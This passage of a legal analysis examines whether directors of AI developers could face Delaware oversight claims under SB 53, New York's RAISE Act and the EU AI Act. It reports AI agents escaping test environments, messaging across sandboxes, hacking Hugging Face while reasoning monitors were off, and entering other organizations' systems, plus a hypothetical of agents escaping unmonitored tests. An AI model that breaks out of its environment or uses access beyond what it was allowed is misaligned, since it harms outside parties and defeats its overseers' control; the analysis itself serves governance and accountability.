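| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
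| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same threat | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who seeks or imposes it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

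The boards of the largest AI developers therefore have positive law to oversee. The Stanford Law School post adds that nearly all the leading developers are Delaware companies with headquarters in California, so the same directors answer to both states' law. (It has California's emergency services office imposing the penalties, but the statute leaves that to a suit by the attorney general.)

Low penalties are probably the wrong reason to doubt that AI safety is mission-critical. For the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large, the maximum penalty for a violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. But the recall and the closing of its plants nearly ruined Blue Bell, and Strine cared about the danger to customers and the existence of detailed law, not the size of the fines. A better reason for doubt is that SB 53 has little of the detail that food law has. It mostly requires developers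 to write down and disclose what they do, and it sets no general limit on how dangerous a model may be.

Strine gave Blue Bell's directors little credit for the company's compliance with food regulations, because most of those rules were not addressed to boards. SB 53, by contrast, requires some reporting to directors. A large developer must have an anonymous channel for employees who work on critical safety risks. At least once a quarter, it must share their reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report. Directors who received these reports could not claim to be unaware of the problems in them. If the board received nothing of the kind, it might have to explain both a violation of law and a missing reporting line.

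The American statutes are also less secure than food or aviation law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress preempted the state laws or a court struck them down, the European rules would remain. But none of the claims that survived in the Delaware cases above rested on foreign law, so a stockholder's claim based on the AI Act alone would be untested.

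### When a company's own framework becomes law

The duty to comply with its own safety framework may be the one that matters most for a Caremark claim against a developer. Many AI developers had already made voluntary promises in published frameworks, but under SB 53 a large developer that ignores its framework breaks the law. The codified text, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* on Public.Law, also forbids false or misleading statements about complying with the framework. It excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to comply.

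Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test each new model for its ability to help build biological weapons. Management skips the test to meet a launch date, and the directors know and say nothing. Before 2026, they could have defended this as a judgment about how much testing was worth the delay. Now they would have knowingly allowed a violation of positive law, which Delaware law treats as disloyal even when the violation is profitable.

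*Clovis* is the nearest precedent, because the court judged the directors by a protocol that the company had chosen itself. But the FDA had agreed to that protocol, whereas California doesn't approve AI developers' frameworks. A developer can also rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. It can also write the framework vaguely from the start, and a promise of "appropriate" testing gives stockholders much less to check than a promise of a specific test. The statute may therefore reward cautious drafting.

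SB 53 also requires the framework to cover the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers produced in training that make a model work. This requirement could change the outcome in a case like SolarWinds. If foreign spies stole a large developer's weights after it had neglected security measures promised in its framework, stockholders could allege a violation of law, which was missing from the SolarWinds case. They would still have to prove that the directors acted in bad faith.

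### Whether voluntary pledges count

On September 29, 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team and an outside auditor assess those controls. An independent committee of the board is to receive reports from those doing the monitoring, the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

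According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since agreed that each will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

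Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements, so breaking it would not violate positive law. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards can still have legal force, because American courts consult them when deciding whether someone was negligent. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat's owner because the boat lacked a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats did not have one. That argument helps people who sue over an injury, but it doesn't help stockholders much, because they must prove bad faith and even gross negligence doesn't qualify.

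The accord could still affect a Caremark claim through the board committee. A committee that meets and receives reports would greatly help directors defeat a first-prong claim, but the same reports could later show that they knew about a particular failure. A company that signed the accord but never set up the committee would struggle to argue that its directors had not thought of safety as something to oversee.

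A pledge can also become legally binding under SB 53, which requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to industry-consensus best practices and to outside assessments of catastrophic risk. If a company writes the accord's audits into its framework, it has to carry them out or face penalties in California. Signatories can avoid this by leaving the accord's commitments out of their frameworks.

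### Harms outside the new laws

The American statutes define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

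Several failures in 2026 were of a kind that can fall below SB 53's reporting threshold. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI 2026). Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without authorization. If an escape injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage, SB 53 requires a report only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent can break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone, and the developer need not report deception that occurs during a test designed to provoke it.

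Such an escape could still matter under SB 53, because a large developer's framework must address models that get around oversight during internal use. If the developer had promised safeguards and failed to implement them, that would be a violation whether or not it had to report the incident. Stockholders would base their claim on the developer's failure to follow its framework rather than on the harm.

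The new American laws are less likely to cover harm that builds up over many separate incidents. If a chatbot gave thousands of users bad medical advice, each incident might fall far below the laws' threshold. Older law on consumer protection or medical devices might apply, depending on what the company sold and what it claimed. If it did, the board's duty would come from that older law, much as with Matera's bank. If no law applied, stockholders could point only to business risk.

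Developers below the computing threshold have no duties under SB 53, even if their models turn out to be dangerous. California's legislature acknowledged in the statute that models from smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

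## Whether a claim against an AI company's board could succeed

No Delaware court seems to have decided whether directors breached their duty of oversight by neglecting AI. Coleman, King and Janvier (2026), lawyers at the firm Akerman, wrote in *Operational AI Washing* that they knew of no final decision as of June 2026, and there are no reports of one since.

Nobody appears to have filed a Delaware complaint over the safety of an AI model, though a stockholder could be preparing one with a books-and-records request, which usually stays private. Stockholders have begun to sue in other courts over other AI harms. In April 2026 an Adobe stockholder filed a derivative suit in federal court in California, accusing the company's directors and officers of knowingly letting it train language models on pirated books. The complaint calls this "bad faith and a violation of positive law", according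 to The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026). Another suit there accuses the board of Alphabet, Google's parent, of ignoring red flags about training on creative works, images and voiceprints, as Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports. The law professor Ann Lipton suggested that early suits of this kind, against executives at Adobe and Microsoft, may be "feelers", according to ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI*. The stockholders' lawyers can point to copyright law, which is old and binding, and to authors who have already sued for money.

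### Whether the standard changes what boards do

A director pays nothing until the company suffers a loss and somebody proves bad faith, but some lawyers think the standard should affect boards long before anyone sues. Patrick Meson, a corporate lawyer at an investment bank, calls the decision to build or deploy AI "a Caremark event" and argues that directors' personal exposure begins before the company switches the system on. He thinks the duty of board-level oversight "almost certainly applies" where AI makes credit decisions or screens for money laundering, and he may be right about the duty.

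Recent rulings favor the skeptics. Several claims survived in the two years after the Blue Bell decision, but since 2023 the Court of Chancery has dismissed claims against the directors of several companies and let others proceed, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). In a case about the pharmacy chain Walgreens, the court warned that deficient claims "do more harm than good", according to Hogan Lovells' *Clem v. Skinner*. Even after the Blue Bell trial, Bloomberg Law described proving directors' bad faith as "seemingly insurmountable".

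Still, a rule that is easy to obey can change behavior even if courts rarely enforce it. Alphabet's stockholders sued over antitrust violations after a books-and-records investigation, and a judge approved a $500 million settlement in September 2025, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. The settlement also gave Alphabet's board a new Risk and Compliance Committee, though no court had found the directors liable. Boeing also made reforms, which Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, attribute to agreements with the Justice Department and the FAA as well as to stockholder settlements and the company's own initiatives.

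### Whether a safety committee defeats the claim

OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in 2024, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, among its first members. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the committee's powers. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, which controls the public benefit corporation that runs the business. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he may attend the corporation's board meetings and receives that board's papers.

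Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information, according to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), a report by advocates who criticize the restructuring. A first-prong claim against OpenAI's directors therefore looks very weak. A stockholder could argue that the corporation's directors deserve no credit for a committee of another board, since Strine counted only what Blue Bell's board had set up to inform itself. But as of September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's, so a judge would probably assume that news reaching one board reached the other.

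Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, and its members work part-time. This is a reasonable criticism of OpenAI's safety oversight, but it helps a stockholder's claim much less, because even a weak oversight system counts as a system unless the directors set it up as a sham.

The other companies' arrangements are less clearly about AI safety. Alphabet's new committee gives its board "direct and regular oversight" of compliance, according to *Response to June 18 Court Order* (2025), a filing in the antitrust case. Meta's board has an audit and risk oversight committee. A general risk committee that never discussed airplane safety did not protect Boeing's directors in 2021. Directors at Alphabet and Meta would therefore need minutes showing that their committees had discussed dangerous models.

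Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, if management concluded that a more capable model did not need stronger safeguards, it had to share the decision and the evidence with the board before deployment. The board committees promised in the White House accord would go further, if the companies do set them up.

### Which events of 2026 could be red flags

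A second-prong claim would more likely start from OpenAI's loss of control over its agents in July. The warnings had begun two months earlier, according to Not For Private Gain:

- In May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance.
- On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities and advised that stopping it "was not required".
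- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on July 7.
- About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The software that normally reads the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble was not running on these tests, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

These look like serious warnings, but employees received them, and it is not publicly known whether the safety committee heard of the earlier failures. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The difference between ignoring and missing would decide a Caremark claim, because bad faith requires knowledge. Attorney General Rob Bonta also wrote that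 OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but he was accusing the company, and a stockholder would have to show that its directors disregarded them.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, its directors could no longer claim to be unaware of the danger. They were in a similar position to Boeing's board after the first crash, and a stockholder would have a better claim over a later escape than over the July one. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI had told the state by November that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the directors saw that number and did nothing, that would be strong evidence against them.

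Other events of the autumn are weaker evidence. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Directors can't conclude from a subpoena alone that their company is breaking the law. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, who accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The dismissals would help a Caremark claim mainly if the researchers had warned directors of a specific violation. In October METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents.

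There is also evidence that OpenAI responded. The company said that its safety committee and outside advisers would take part in a review, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. In August it announced new safeguards and slowed its training. In September it shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These steps don't prove that the board itself acted, but they look more like Boeing's response in 2024 than its response in 2018. But OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, barely five weeks after disclosing the attack. A judge would probably leave that decision to the directors unless they knew that the new run broke the law.

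It might be hard to show that OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI has two safety frameworks, and it wrote the narrower one, from May 2026, to comply with SB 53. Not For Private Gain says the newer framework largely covers models OpenAI releases, while the older one also covers models it uses internally. If so, directors who tolerated a breach of the older framework during internal tests might not have allowed any violation of SB 53, although California's other laws could still apply.

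### One company under three boards

Suppose Corvane, a fictional Delaware company, trains frontier models. It has published a framework under SB 53 promising to use software to monitor every agent during internal tests. In June, agents escape from an unmonitored test and shut down a payment network. Corvane pays $600 million in settlements and penalties, and a stockholder sues the directors. The table applies Strine's six allegations to three possible Corvane boards.

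| Strine's allegation | Board with no safety reporting | Board with a committee and quarterly reports | Same board after shelving a written warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No committee for the risk | True | False | False |
| No process that makes management report | True | False | False |
| No schedule for discussing the risk | True | False | False |
| Warnings stopped at management | True: two earlier escapes | False: the committee heard of both | False: the warning went to the committee |
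| Board heard good news but not bad | True: test scores and sales | False | False |
| No regular discussion in the minutes | True | False | False |
| Likely result | First-prong claim survives | Dismissal | Second-prong claim survives |

The board with no safety reporting is in the same position as Blue Bell's board. Its directors might answer that Corvane had published its framework and filed its reports with California, but in *Marchand*, Strine rejected a similar defense based on food inspections. The stockholder could proceed to discovery, but would still have to prove at trial that the directors' inaction was deliberate.

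In another version of the example, Corvane has a committee that meets every quarter. The committee learns of the two earlier escapes and asks for a plan. By June, management has put monitors on two-thirds of the tests and expects to finish in the autumn, but the agents escape from one of the tests without monitors. The directors know Corvane is not yet keeping its promise, but management is making a real effort to fix the problem. After *TransUnion* and the 2026 Boeing ruling, the claim would probably fail. It would be stronger if the directors had agreed to delay the monitors to protect sales, which would resemble the allegations in *Brewer v. Turner*.

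Coleman and colleagues give an example of minutes that would help such a committee, in which the directors ask about a backlog in checking models, request written answers within 30 days, and schedule a follow-up. The lawyers say that such a record satisfies both prongs, which seems too generous. If the answers never came and nobody asked again, the same minutes would show that the directors knew of the backlog and failed to pursue it.

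In the case of the board that shelves the warning, Corvane's head of security writes to the committee in March that a third of the tests have no monitors, that this violates the framework and therefore SB 53, and that agents have already escaped twice this way. She asks the directors to stop those tests. The chief executive wants to launch a model in May, so the committee takes the memo off its agenda and never returns to it. Every answer in the table is the same as for the board that acted, because Strine's six allegations concern the absence of a reporting system. The second-prong claim survives because the directors received a specific warning of an illegal practice, the practice caused the loss, and they chose not to respond. If she had complained only that the safety team was short of staff, a judge would probably have treated the shortage as a business risk.

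### Loss and causation

Corvane's stockholder can sue because the escape cost Corvane money. A near miss, however dangerous, might cost a company almost nothing. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over escaped agents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order rather than damages. If the nonprofits win, the order could change how the companies test their models but leave their stockholders little to recover. California is seeking civil penalties from OpenAI, which a stockholder could count as a loss to the company.

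If a model caused thousands of deaths, the stockholder could claim only for what the company had to pay the victims' families and for the customers it lost. That total could be far less than the harm to the public, because a bankrupt company cannot pay for all the damage.

The stockholder must also connect the loss to the directors, which Slights expected to be difficult in *Clovis*. This is fairly easy in the version where Corvane shelved the memo, because the head of security had asked the board to stop the very tests that went wrong. It is harder if the board never heard anything, because the stockholder would have to show that directors with a proper reporting system would have learned of the danger and acted before June.

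### Private companies and public benefit corporations

A private developer has few stockholders. The largest are often investors who can raise concerns with management directly, and they may want to take part in the next funding round. But Blue Bell was private too, and one stockholder was enough to bring the suit. AI companies also pay many employees partly in shares, so a former safety researcher might own some. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. A public offering would give it many more potential plaintiffs.

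If a developer went bankrupt, its creditors' representative could sue instead. At the drug maker Teligent, an administrator appointed after the bankruptcy brought the claims for the company itself. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* explains that he did not have to show demand futility. A suit brought this way therefore avoids one of the largest obstacles.

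OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Under Delaware law, stockholders can sue to enforce that balance only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A Caremark claim enforces the ordinary duty of loyalty instead, so the threshold probably doesn't apply.

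OpenAI's charter may help a stockholder suing the board. On safety and security, it requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. If directors set aside a safety warning to avoid delaying a launch, they could not defend the choice by citing the revenue. But the charter would protect them if a stockholder complained that they had halted a profitable model out of caution.

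The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could also face a claim that does not depend on stockholders. They owe duties to the public the nonprofit serves, and the California Attorney General has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts in the state. An attorney general who thought the directors had neglected safety could act without first showing that OpenAI had lost money.

### Companies outside Delaware

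SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Under a 2025 Texas law, stockholders suing directors of a listed company must show fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. The company may also bar derivative suits by anyone who owns less than a set share of its stock, up to 3%. In a very large company, 3% can be worth billions of dollars.

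If Corvane were incorporated in Texas, the shelved memo could still support a claim, because the directors knew of a violation of law and let it continue. A board that never asked about safety would face much less risk of liability in Texas than in Delaware, since its failure to ask would hardly prove a knowing violation on its own. Delaware also has to compete for companies. Before the Blue Bell trial, the lawyer Frank Favia told Bloomberg Law that a ruling friendly to boards could help Delaware's court compete with Texas and Nevada, and that one friendly to stockholders could put it at a disadvantage.

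### Delaware's 2025 amendments

In March 2025, Delaware's legislature passed SB 21, which made oversight claims harder to prepare. A books-and-records request now mostly covers formal papers such as minutes, and materials that directors received in connection with actions they took. To get anything else, such as internal emails, a stockholder generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. If a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

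Jack Marchand could probably still build his case today, because he relied mainly on what Blue Bell's minutes left out. The stockholder with the strongest claim against Corvane might do worse. The head of security's memo reached the committee, but the committee took no action on it, so Corvane could argue that the statute does not require it to hand over the memo.

SB 21 also makes it harder to challenge the independence of directors at listed companies. If the board has found a director independent under stock exchange rules, the law presumes that he is disinterested in transactions to which he is not a party. A stockholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise. The provision addresses conflicts of interest in transactions, and its effect on demand futility in oversight cases is less clear. It would not help the directors of a private developer.

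In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21's protections for transactions involving conflicts of interest. SB 21's limits on books-and-records requests, which were not at issue, remain in force and make lawsuits by others more valuable to stockholders. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI has answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If California's lawsuit reveals documents showing what OpenAI's managers told the safety committee before July, stockholders could use those documents even though they could not have obtained them on their own.
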